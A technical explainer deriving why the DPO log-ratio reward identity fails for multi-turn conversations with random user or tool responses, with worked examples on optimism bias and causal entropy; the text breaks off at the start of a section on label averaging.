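# Random user and tool responses in multi-turn direct preference optimization: why the log-ratio reward identity fails and what can replace it

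## Direct preference optimization and conversations with outside turns

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A judge, usually a person and sometimes another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses with high scores. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function.

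The derivation of that loss assumes one prompt followed by one response written entirely by the model. Language models now also work in longer exchanges, where some of the text comes from outside, such as a customer's answer to a question or a program's error message, and the model carries on from there. Whether the DPO loss still finds the best model depends on how predictable that outside text is.

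### Preference pairs and the objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The record shows which response won and says nothing about the margin. To get numbers out of such records, researchers assume a rule for how judges choose. The standard rule, the Bradley-Terry model, gives every response a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference between two rewards:

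```
P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88% (calculated here). Lambert (2026) points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons between responses to one prompt therefore cannot reveal any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, and DPO makes use of this.

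The other ingredient is a statement of what training should achieve. Call the model a policy, π: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which training starts. The KL-regularized objective asks for a policy that earns high reward without moving far from the reference:

```
maximize over π:   E( r(x, y) ) − beta · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )
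```

E stands for the average over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of the log of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The larger beta is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase reward. The penalty is useful because a reward learned from comparisons only approximates what people want. Lambert describes how models trained too hard on such a reward keep scoring higher while their answers get worse.

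### The single-turn derivation

Four lines lead from the objective to a reward difference that contains no reward model:

```
optimal policy:      π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/beta ) / Z(x)

normalizer:          Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/beta )

reward:              r(x, y) = beta log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + beta log Z(x)

reward difference:   r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)
                       = beta log( π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) )
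                       − beta log( π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )
```

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Lambert proves this by dividing the objective by minus beta, which turns the maximization into a minimization, and then adding and subtracting log Z(x). The result is the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula for the optimal policy, minus log Z(x). Because log Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence has to be minimized. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is that right-hand side.

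The normalizer, or partition function, Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Taking logs of the formula for the optimal policy and solving for r gives the reward in terms of the policy and Z(x). Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels the beta log Z(x) term, which is the same in both because the responses answer the same prompt.

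Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model, with the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π*, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

```
loss = −log σ( beta log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) )
             − beta log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )
```

The log-ratio is the log of a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Direct preference optimization uses beta times the log-ratio as the reward. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The log-ratios are then 0.69 and −0.69, the implied reward difference is 0.14, and the implied chance that the preferred response wins is 53% (calculated for this report). If judges choose the preferred response far more often than that, the loss pushes the two probabilities further apart. The push is strongest on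 pairs where the rejected response still has the higher log-ratio.

Direct preference optimization relies on two conditions. The two responses being compared share a prompt, and therefore a normalizer. The policy also assigns a probability to every word of the response, so it can shift probability freely from any response to any other. In a conversation with outside turns, the first condition can still hold for the opening prompt, but the second fails because the policy doesn't control the probabilities of user and tool responses.

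### States, actions and observations

Lambert describes standard RLHF as having no state transitions, since prompts come from a dataset and a response does not determine the next prompt. In a conversation, a response partly determines the next prompt. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) worked with models that solve mathematical problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing. They used a Markov decision process, the usual way in reinforcement learning to describe a task in which each choice affects the situation the next choice is made in.

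The first state s_1 is the prompt. At turn h the model receives the state s_h, which is the history so far, and produces an action a_h, which is a full turn of text rather than a single word. The outside world then returns an observation o_h, and the next state is s_{h+1} = (s_h, a_h, o_h). The exchange ends with a last action after at most H turns. The trajectory τ is the sequence from the prompt to that last action.

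The same framework fits other settings with little change. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025), an action may be a shell command, and the observation is compiler output or a test result. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which deals with conversational agents, treats everything the environment returns between two of the agent's actions as one observation, such as a customer's message and any data that come with it.

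For example, a customer writes to a shop that her new kettle arrived broken. The model asks whether she would like a refund or a replacement. She chooses a replacement.

| Term | Symbol | In the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| State | s_1 | The complaint about the kettle, which is also the prompt |
| Action | a_1 | The model's question about a refund or a replacement |
| Observation | o_1 | The customer's answer |
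| Transition | from (s_1, a_1) to s_2 | The step from complaint and question to a history that includes her answer |

The model arranges the replacement in its next turn, which starts from s_2. But the user might have asked for a refund instead, and the model would then have continued from a different s_2. This transition is therefore random, meaning that the history and the model's turn allow more than one observation. A transition is fixed if they allow only one.

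A Python interpreter usually gives fixed transitions, because it returns the same output for the same code unless the code does something like read the clock or draw random numbers. Xiong and colleagues rely on this for mathematics, where the model's code determines the output in most problems. They contrast this with chats with a human, or with another language model standing in for one.

Both kinds of transition can occur in one task. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents that can query and change a database and also talk to a simulated user. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes its transitions as deterministic when the agent calls a database tool and stochastic when it writes to the user. A language model samples the user's next message, such as "Yes, I also want to cancel another flight." The simulated user follows an instruction that the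 agent cannot see and may reveal it gradually. So even a customer who knows exactly what she wants can be unpredictable to the agent, because the state contains only what she has said so far.

User turns can also be deterministic by design. *DRIFT* (2026), a method for training models to correct their own answers over several turns, uses a program that checks each answer and, if it is wrong, appends a stock message such as "Incorrect, please try again" as the user turn. The algebra depends on the number of possible observations, regardless of who or what produces them.

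The probability of a trajectory shows where the policy's influence stops:

```
P(τ | x) = π(a_1|s_1) · P(o_1|s_1, a_1) · π(a_2|s_2) · P(o_2|s_2, a_2) · … · π(a_H|s_H)
```

Training can change the factors marked π but not those marked P, which are the probabilities of the user's or tool's responses. The model can influence which responses arrive through what it writes, but once it has written its turn, it has no further influence on the response to that turn.

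Judges compare whole trajectories. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a judge can hardly tell whether the model should answer a user at once or ask a clarifying question without seeing how the user reacts and what the model does next. Xiong and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry model to a reward u(τ) for the complete trajectory. For math problems, u can be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The two trajectories in a pair start from the same prompt but may have nothing else in common, so one may have won because the model acted better or because the user happened to give an easier answer.

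### The soft values Q and V

The objective for a conversation charges the KL penalty at each of the model's turns:

```
maximize over π:   E( u(τ) − beta · Σ_h KL( π(·|s_h) ‖ π_ref(·|s_h) ) )
```

Xiong and colleagues (who write eta for what is beta here) solve it backwards from the last turn. Given the history, the last turn is an ordinary single-turn problem, so the formula for the optimal policy applies as before. The value of the solution at that turn is the expected reward minus the penalty. They average this value over the observations that could follow the previous action to measure how good that action was, which makes the previous turn a single-turn problem too. They repeat this until they reach the prompt.

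The soft value V(s) is the expected future reward minus the KL penalty, starting from state s under the optimal policy. The soft action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation after the model has taken action a but before the user or tool responds. "Soft" refers to the penalty, which keeps the optimal policy from putting all its probability on the single best action.

```
Q(s_h, a_h) = E over o_h of V(s_{h+1})      (on the last turn, Q = u)

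V(s_h) = beta log Z(s_h) = beta log Σ_a π_ref(a|s_h) · exp( Q(s_h, a)/beta )
```

In the kettle exchange, suppose that three in four customers answer that they want a refund, and that a history ending in that answer has a value of 1.0. The fourth wants a replacement, which is harder to arrange, so a history ending in that answer has a value of 0.2. The model's question has Q = 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Let the only other action be to issue a refund without asking, with Q = 0.4, and let the reference policy choose each action half the time. With beta at 0.5, V(s_1) is 0.64 and the optimal policy asks the question 69% of the time (calculated for this report). V(s_1) lies between the average of the two action values, 0.6, and the larger value, 0.8, and it moves toward 0.8 as beta shrinks.

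V averages over the model's own actions by taking the log of averaged exponentials, which gives more weight to better options because the policy can choose them. Q takes a plain average over observations, since the policy can't choose those. If transitions are deterministic, the plain average has only one term and drops out. *Q♯* (2025) makes this assumption for language-model training, so its recursion reduces to a single average of exponentiated total reward over exchanges drawn from the reference policy.

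Conventions differ between papers. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses a more general recursion with a reward at every step, so that its Q is the immediate reward plus the expected next value. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The next state is then just the old text with one token added, which makes every transition fixed by construction. They also fold beta log π_ref into Q. In the notation of Xiong and colleagues the reference policy stays outside, and the optimal policy is

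```
π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / beta )
```

Taking logs shows that beta times the log-ratio of one turn equals Q(s, a) − V(s). With a single turn, Q is the reward and V is beta log Z(x), which gives the DPO formula. With several turns, the reward can be recovered from the sum of the log-ratios only if the intermediate values cancel (telescope). Random observations leave a term that does not cancel.

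## The reward identity with fixed and with random observations

To use DPO on conversations, one needs an equation that gives the reward of a whole trajectory in terms of log-ratios. The starting point is the formula for the optimal policy at one turn, which holds for fixed and random observations alike:

```
beta log( π*(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) = Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_h)
```

Summing this over the turns gives the total of the log-ratios on the left and a series of Q and V terms on the right. If the history and the model's turn determine the observation, Q(s_h, a_h) equals V(s_{h+1}), so each Q cancels the V of the following turn. If the observation is random, Q(s_h, a_h) is an average of V over the possible next states, and the trajectory contains only one of them.

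### Fixed transitions

Rafailov and colleagues worked out the fixed case for single tokens. Each token a_t can earn a reward r(s_t, a_t), and the reward of the response is the sum. If a judge scores only complete responses, r is zero until the last token. The Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of the state after it, then makes Q the token's own reward plus the value of the text it leads to. Combining it with the formula for the optimal policy removes Q:

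```
Bellman equation:   Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1})

optimal policy:     Q(s_t, a_t) = beta log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_t)

reward:             r(s_t, a_t) = beta log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) )
                                + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})
```

For a response of three tokens, the values add up as follows:

```
  V(s_1) − V(s_2)
+ V(s_2) − V(s_3)
+ V(s_3) − V(s_4)
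= V(s_1) − V(s_4)
= V(s_1)
```

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The last state has a value of zero because no reward can follow it. For a response of any length,

```
Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = beta Σ_t log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_1)
```

V(s_1) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, just as beta log Z(x) did. Both responses must be complete, because if a judge compared two unfinished responses on the rewards earned so far, the values of their last states would stay in the equation.

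The reward line also implies that beta times a single token's log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. This sum is the token's advantage, Q minus V. Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary to $250,000 and changed the entry-level job to a management position. The token log-ratios changed noticeably at both errors and little elsewhere, although the training data contained only judgments of whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative observation from a few examples.

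Telescoping also works for part of a response, which led to a second test. Under the optimal policy, the most probable continuation also has the highest sum of reward, closeness to the reference policy and remaining value, so searching for more probable text should find better text. Keeping five candidate continuations at each step instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 against the preferred summaries in the test data. With more than five candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign of over-optimization, because a trained policy only approximates π* and a wide search finds its errors.

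In their main theorem, they prove that log-ratios can represent any token-level reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model. The log-ratio reward differs from the reward r only by the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. They cite a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and others that adding such a difference to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and add that the preference probabilities also stay the same because the differences telescope.

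The same algebra covers whole turns. With a trajectory reward u(τ) that arrives at the end and observations that the history fixes, the intermediate values cancel and leave

```
u(τ) = beta Σ_h log( π*(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) + V(s_1)
```

Putting the difference between two such rewards into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss that Xiong and colleagues call multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO:

```
loss = −log σ( beta Σ_h log( π_θ(a_h^w|s_h^w)/π_ref(a_h^w|s_h^w) )
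             − beta Σ_h log( π_θ(a_h^l|s_h^l)/π_ref(a_h^l|s_h^l) ) )
```

The letters w and l mark the preferred and the rejected trajectory. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2025 is the one to use when implementing the loss. An earlier version puts the two trajectories in the opposite order, which would train the model toward the rejected one, and omits the KL coefficient from two intermediate equations.

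Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same kind of sum without a KL penalty or a reference policy, for agents that receive a single reward at the end of each trajectory. With deterministic transitions, the total reward of every trajectory equals the sum over its steps of Q minus the next V. Their V is the largest Q available in a state, so the cancellation depends on the transitions, not on the soft values that the KL penalty produces. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also assumes deterministic transitions when extending DPO to Markov decision processes.

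The reward identity still holds when the randomness comes from somewhere other than the observations. Chen and colleagues allow the starting state and the observed reward to be random. Rafailov and colleagues extend their result to image generators that remove noise step by step. Each step is a random draw from the policy, but the picture it produces is the action and fully determines the next state. They also sketch a system in which a language model rewrites a user's request and an image model draws the result. Training adjusts both models, so the picture counts as an action. If training could not change the image model, for example because another company ran it, the picture would be a random observation.

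Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full trajectories could also teach web-browsing agents to explore, using feedback only on the final answer. Their proof covers such an agent only if the history and the query together determine the result.

### Random observations

Xiong and colleagues start from the same formula for the optimal policy. With random observations, Q is the expected value of the next state, except on the last turn, where it is u(τ). Putting this in place of Q gives one equation per turn:

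```
turns 1 to H−1:   E( V(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h )
                     = beta log( π*(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) + V(s_h)

turn H:           u(τ) = beta log( π*(a_H|s_H)/π_ref(a_H|s_H) ) + V(s_H)
```

Adding all H equations puts u(τ) and H−1 averages on the left, and the log-ratios and the values V(s_1) to V(s_H) on the right. Moving the averages to the right pairs each value from V(s_2) onward with the average that came before it:

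```
u(τ) = beta Σ_h log( π*(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h) )                     (A)

     + V(s_1)                                                         (B)

     + Σ_{h=1}^{H−1} [ V(s_{h+1}) − E( V(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h ) ]      (C)
```

Xiong and colleagues label the three parts (A), (B) and (C). Part (A) is the sum of log-ratios from the fixed case, and part (B) still cancels between two trajectories with the same prompt. Part (C), the leftover term, measures how much better or worse the exchange went than could be expected when the model took each turn.

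The kettle exchange shows the three parts in numbers. As before, three in four customers want a refund (value 1.0) and the fourth a replacement (value 0.2). Suppose that the optimal and the reference policy write the same closing turn once the customer has answered. That turn then has a log-ratio of zero, and the reward equals V(s_2). With beta at 0.5 (worked here):

| Exchange | (A) Log-ratios times beta | (B) V(s_1) | (C) Leftover term | Reward |
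|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, customer wants a refund | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Question, customer wants a replacement | 0.16 | 0.64 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Refund without asking | −0.24 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.40 |

The model makes the same choices in the first two exchanges, so their log-ratios are equal. Their rewards differ by 0.8 only because one customer wanted something easier. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the refund exchange 69% of the time, while the optimal policy's log-ratios imply 50%. Between the replacement exchange and the refund without asking, the log-ratios favor the wrong one. They imply that the replacement exchange is preferred 60% of the time, while the rewards imply 45%. How much such mismatches distort the trained policy depends on how often each observation occurs.

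A dataset of comparisons lacks the information needed to correct for the leftover term. Since V(s) is beta log Z(s), part (C) consists of normalizers. These cancel in the single-turn case but not here, because the preferred and rejected trajectories pass through different states. The term also contains an average over all the replies the user might have given, while the dataset includes only the actual reply. In slides on the paper, Xiong and colleagues write that with random observations "direct learning from dataset seems to be impossible." They propose training a second network to estimate the values.

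The formula for the optimal policy still holds when observations are random. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) derive the same KL-regularized Bellman equations for language models whose next state is the old text plus one token. They note in a footnote that their results generally hold for stochastic transitions too. This is true of the equations if they use the expectation of the next state's value. The training losses need more care because they square the gap between Q and a target built from one observed next state. With random observations, the average squared gap for the correct Q equals the variance of the next state's value (derived here). Chen and colleagues correct for this in their general algorithm by subtracting the lowest loss achievable with an extra class of helper functions. Their algorithm for deterministic transitions omits these functions.

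The log-ratio remains a sound reward for ordinary reinforcement learning even when observations are random. Suppose an engineer already had π* and used beta log(π*/π_ref) as the reward at every turn, with the same KL penalty as before. Every state would have a soft value of zero, Q would equal the reward, and the best policy would again be π* (derived here). Rafailov and colleagues proved that switching to the log-ratio reward changes neither the best policy nor the preference probabilities. With random observations, only the result about the best policy still holds. DPO needs the result about preference probabilities because it learns from preferences.

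### Properties of the leftover term

Each part of the leftover term is a value minus its expectation, so it averages to zero over the observations that could follow a given history and action. The sum over turns therefore also averages to zero, whichever policy produced the trajectories.

The leftover term may not average zero in a selected group of trajectories. Selecting by a later action can shift the average. For example, a model usually arranges a replacement only for a customer who asked for one, and in the kettle exchange every trajectory with that request has a leftover term of −0.6. A judge's choice can also shift it. If two exchanges both open with the question and a judge picks the better one, the leftover term averages 0.06 for the winner and −0.06 for the loser (calculated for this report). Preference data by definition sort trajectories into winners and losers, so a zero average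 over all trajectories doesn't make the term harmless.

Starting two trajectories from a longer shared history removes only part of the problem. The terms up to the last shared state are identical in both and cancel. After that, each trajectory receives its own observations, so the remaining terms can differ even if the model writes the same next turn in both.

Xiong and colleagues name two conditions that make the term zero for every trajectory. The first is H = 1, where the exchange ends before any observation arrives. The second is that the history determines each observation, so each value equals its expectation. The term is also zero if the observations vary but all lead to equally valuable states (derived here). For example, one customer may write "refund please" and another "I'd like my money back", but both messages leave the model in states of equal value. A user whose wording is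 unpredictable may therefore cause no error, while a tool that returns only "yes" or "no" can cause a large one.

For the general case, Xiong and colleagues give a bound. With probability at least 0.9,

```
|(C)| ≤ 4 · sqrt( σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_{H−1}² )
```

where σ_h² is the variance of V(s_{h+1}) given the history and the model's turn. They attribute the bound to "some simple math" without showing the steps. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its mean, is enough to obtain it (worked here). Each turn's contribution averages zero whatever happened earlier, so the contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add. A random quantity lies more than four standard deviations from its mean at most one time in sixteen, so the bound holds at least 94% of the time. This argument assumes that the variances are the same along every path. If they depend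 on the path, it still works with the sum replaced by its average over trajectories.

The bound is loose. In the kettle exchange the variance is 0.12, so the bound is about 1.4, while the leftover term cannot exceed 0.6 in size (calculated for this report). For rewards between 0 and 1, σ_h can be as large as 0.5, in which case a single observation gives a bound of 2, twice the largest possible difference between two rewards. The bound is more useful for showing how the term scales. It shrinks to zero as the observations become predictable in value, and if every turn has the same variance, four times as many observations only double it.

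### Why the environment's probabilities cancel and the values may not

The probabilities of user and tool responses always cancel when one divides a trajectory's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy:

```
P_π(τ|x)       π(a_1|s_1)     · P(o_1|s_1, a_1) · π(a_2|s_2)     · …
----------  =  -----------------------------------------------------
P_ref(τ|x)     π_ref(a_1|s_1) · P(o_1|s_1, a_1) · π_ref(a_2|s_2) · …

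            =  product over h of  π(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h)
```

Both policies face the same user, so every factor P appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, however random the user is. This cancellation also explains why the KL penalties at each turn add up to the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories (derived here).

Because P cancels, one can treat the whole trajectory as a single response and put the ratio into the ordinary DPO loss. This gives the M-DPO loss, which does not contain P. Xiong and colleagues point out that their own derivation gives the same formula, but that it does not always lead to the optimal policy. They consider it valid only if the leftover term is zero, so the user's randomness can still matter even though P is absent from the loss. The loss looks the same and runs without error whether or not the term is zero,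 so an engineer cannot tell from the code whether the condition holds.

The factors P cancel in the probability ratio because it compares two policies on the same trajectory, so the observations are the same on both sides. Values don't cancel this way, because a preference compares two trajectories under one reward. Each value after the first cancels only if it equals the value expected one turn earlier in the same trajectory, before the observation was known.

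The shortcut fails at the step where the single-turn derivation lets the policy set the probability of every response. For trajectories, that derivation names the following distribution as the best one:

```
P*(τ|x) = P_ref(τ|x) · exp( u(τ)/beta ) / Z(x)
```

The exponential factor raises the probability of every trajectory with a high reward, including those whose reward is high because of a lucky observation. This is harmless when observations are fixed, because the only possible reply has a probability of 1 both before and after the factor is applied. In the kettle exchange, the formula requires 94% of the customers who hear the question to want a refund (calculated here), but only 75% do, and changing the policy can't raise that share.

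## Two errors that random observations cause

When the single-turn formula requires more refund requests than customers make, the result of training depends on whether the loss includes the user's words. Because a language model can assign a probability to any text, including a customer's answer, an engineer can leave the observation tokens in the loss and train on them as if the model had written them. The engineer can instead mask these tokens, so that the observations stay in the model's context but the loss contains only the log-ratios of the model's own turns.

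When observations are random, training causes an error whether the loss includes the observations or masks them. If the loss includes them, the model learns to overestimate the chance of favorable observations and so overvalues risky actions, which is optimism bias. If the loss masks them, the model learns how often an action wins comparisons, which can differ from the action's average reward. This error, label averaging, can make a risky action look better or worse than it is.

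### Two gambles and a safe action

Suppose the model can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0, or a gamble, whose reward depends on the observation. Gamble A gives a reward of +4 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. It could be a long database search that usually wastes the user's time but sometimes finds what she needs. Gamble B gives +1 with probability 0.7 and −4 otherwise, like a cleanup command that usually saves a step but sometimes deletes an important file.

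Beta is 1, and the reference policy chooses the gamble half the time. After the observation, the model writes a standard closing turn, which has a log-ratio of zero. A judge compares finished exchanges according to the Bradley-Terry model, using the reward each exchange actually received. The data are unlimited and cover every possible exchange, and the policy can fit any probabilities the loss requires, so any remaining error comes from the loss itself. All calculations with these gambles were done for this report.

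The correct value of a gamble is its expected reward:

```
gamble A:   0.3 · 4 + 0.7 · (−1) =  0.50
gamble B:   0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (−4) = −0.50
```

The optimal policy therefore takes gamble A 62% of the time and gamble B 38% of the time. It still takes the bad gamble fairly often because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy.

### Optimism bias

Xiong and colleagues describe earlier work, including a 2024 method by Yuan and others, that takes everything after the prompt as one action and puts it into the ordinary DPO loss. Messages from outside then count as text that the model generated, and each observation adds a term to the trajectory's log-ratio:

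```
beta Σ_h log( π_θ(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h) )
   + beta Σ_h log( π_θ(o_h|s_h, a_h)/π_ref(o_h|s_h, a_h) )
```

In the second sum, π_θ(o_h|s_h, a_h) is the trained model's prediction of the observation. Unlike the environment's own probabilities, these terms don't cancel, because training changes the model's predictions but can't change the user. The model can now match the reward difference of every pair exactly. The ideal solution has the same form as P*(τ|x), with each trajectory's probability under the reference model weighted by exp( u(τ)/beta ).

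In use, the model writes only its own turns and a real user writes the rest. What matters is therefore how probable this solution makes each action. Adding up the probabilities of all the observations that could follow an action gives the upper line below, where s' is the next state and ∝ means "is proportional to" (worked here, for a reference model that predicts observations correctly):

```
unmasked solution:   π(a|s)  ∝ π_ref(a|s) · E( exp( V(s')/beta ) )

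optimal policy:      π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp( E( V(s') )/beta )
```

The optimal policy averages the values first and then takes the exponential. The unmasked solution does this in the opposite order, so it acts as if the value of an action were beta log E exp(V/beta) instead of E V. For the two gambles this gives

```
gamble A:   log( 0.3 · e^4 + 0.7 · e^−1 ) = log( 16.38 + 0.26 )  = 2.81

gamble B:   log( 0.7 · e^1 + 0.3 · e^−4 ) = log( 1.903 + 0.005 ) = 0.65
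```

The trained policy takes gamble A 94% of the time instead of 62%, and gamble B 66% of the time instead of 38%. The good outcome contributes nearly all of each sum. Leaving out the bad outcome would give 4 + log 0.3 = 2.80 for gamble A and 1 + log 0.7 = 0.64 for gamble B, so gamble B's possible loss of 4 has almost no effect.

Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behavior when they averaged normalizers over random transitions. The agent acts as if it could choose any transition in exchange for a penalty equal to the transition's negative log probability. For gamble A, the penalty for the good observation is −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and the agent accepts it for a reward of 4.

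### The same bias in control as inference

Researchers had described this bias long before DPO, in work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as inferring what the agent probably did, given that things went well. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) gives every step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal. The probability that it was optimal is the exponential of its reward. This requires that no reward be positive, which can be ensured by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. Given that every step was optimal, Bayes' rule makes a trajectory's probability proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward. When beta is 1 and π_ref is the original policy, this is the unmasked solution above.

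Levine then works backwards from the last step and computes the probability that everything from a given point on is optimal. The logs of these probabilities are soft values:

```
fixed transition:    Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s')

random transition:   Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E( exp( V(s') ) )
```

This is the usual Bellman equation when the transition is fixed, but when it is random, one very valuable outcome can dominate the result even if the likely outcomes are terrible. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and the resulting behavior risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the equation with a temperature in place of beta and draws the same conclusion.

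The cause is that knowing that things went well also tells one something about the user. Among successful exchanges, helpful answers are more common than among all exchanges. In the unmasked solution for gamble A, the model predicts the good observation 98% of the time, although it occurs 30% of the time. Levine interprets this as an agent that controls both its own actions and the transitions, but pays a penalty when the transitions depart from the true ones. The formula for the KL-regularized optimum makes this exact if the observation takes the place of the response (worked here):

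```
beta log E( exp( V/beta ) )  =  max over q of [ E_q( V ) − beta · KL( q ‖ P ) ]
```

P is the true distribution of observations and q is an imagined one. For gamble A, the imagined user gives the good answer 98% of the time, which is worth 3.92 on average. Subtracting the penalty of 1.11 for imagining this user gives the 2.81 calculated above.

Levine removes the bias by requiring q to equal P, so that only the policy can change. This makes the penalty zero and restores the expected value of the next state. Rahme and Adams reach a similar correction by treating a probability distribution over states as a single state, which changes predictably under each action. They then approximate the average of the normalizers with a geometric mean, whose log is the expected value. For gamble A, the geometric mean of e^4 and e^−1, weighted by their probabilities, is e^0.5, and its log is the correct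 value, 0.50.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, addressed this problem when predicting a person's actions, or inferring her goals, from records of her behavior in a random environment. Under the principle of maximum entropy, one chooses the least committed distribution that fits the records. An earlier method by Ziebart and others applied the principle to whole sequences and then summed over the future states. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey argue that this is wrong for a person who acts before she knows what will happen, because future states cannot influence earlier actions. Their causal entropy measures the uncertainty of each action given only the states up to that point.

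```
causal:          log Z(s, a) = r(s, a) + E( log Z(s') )

summed future:   log Z(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E( Z(s') )
```

The causal line follows from their first theorem, and the other line is their formula for the summed version, rewritten here as a recursion. With beta at 1, log Z is the soft value, so the causal line gives the correct value and the other gives the optimistic one. They also prove that the causal solution has the smallest worst-case prediction error when states appear one at a time, a guarantee that the summed version lacks. Their helicopter experiment compares causal entropy with a different kind of method, so it does not show how much harm the optimism does in practice.

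Later textbook accounts favor the causal method. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the non-causal method as counting "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment rather than the person's choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends causal entropy whenever transitions are random.

The log of averaged exponentials causes no optimism bias when every random draw in the average is a token that the model chose. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to train models that write programs, and it meets this condition by assuming that the environment has no randomness.

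### The size of the optimism

Jensen's inequality shows that the bias always has the same direction. The exponential function curves upward, so the average of exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the average. Taking logs gives

```
beta log E( exp( V/beta ) )  ≥  E( V )
```

The two sides are equal only if the value of the next state does not vary. If V follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance v, the excess has a simple form (worked here):

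```
E( exp( V/beta ) )              = exp( μ/beta + v/(2 beta²) )

beta log E( exp( V/beta ) )     = μ + v/(2 beta)
```

The bias grows with the variance of the luck and shrinks as beta grows. Suppose that beta is 0.1, a risky action has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a safe action has the same expected value. The excess is then 0.2, which shifts the log-odds by 0.2/0.1 = 2. If the reference policy takes the risky action half the time, the optimal policy does too, but the unmasked policy takes it 88% of the time (worked here).

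For other distributions, the formula is a good approximation only if the variation in value is small compared with beta. It gives 3.13 for gamble A, close to the true 2.81. For gamble B it gives 2.13, which is more than the gamble's highest possible value. Gambles with a rare large loss have much less optimism than their variance suggests, because the loss contributes almost nothing after exponentiation and the other outcomes are modest.

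Raising beta reduces the optimism, but it also holds the policy close to the reference and prevents most of the improvement training could make. Cohen and colleagues point out, for the model's own choices, that this kind of average approaches the plain mean when beta is large and the maximum when beta is small. Gamble A appears to be worth 0.78 with beta at 10 and 3.88 with beta at 0.1.

Longer conversations make the optimism worse. If each turn adds independent, normally distributed luck with the same variance, four times as many random observations cause four times as much optimism, because the excesses add up (derived here). The typical size of the leftover term only doubles, because good and bad luck partly offset each other. The optimistic average counts good luck much more heavily, so bad luck offsets less of it.

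### Label averaging

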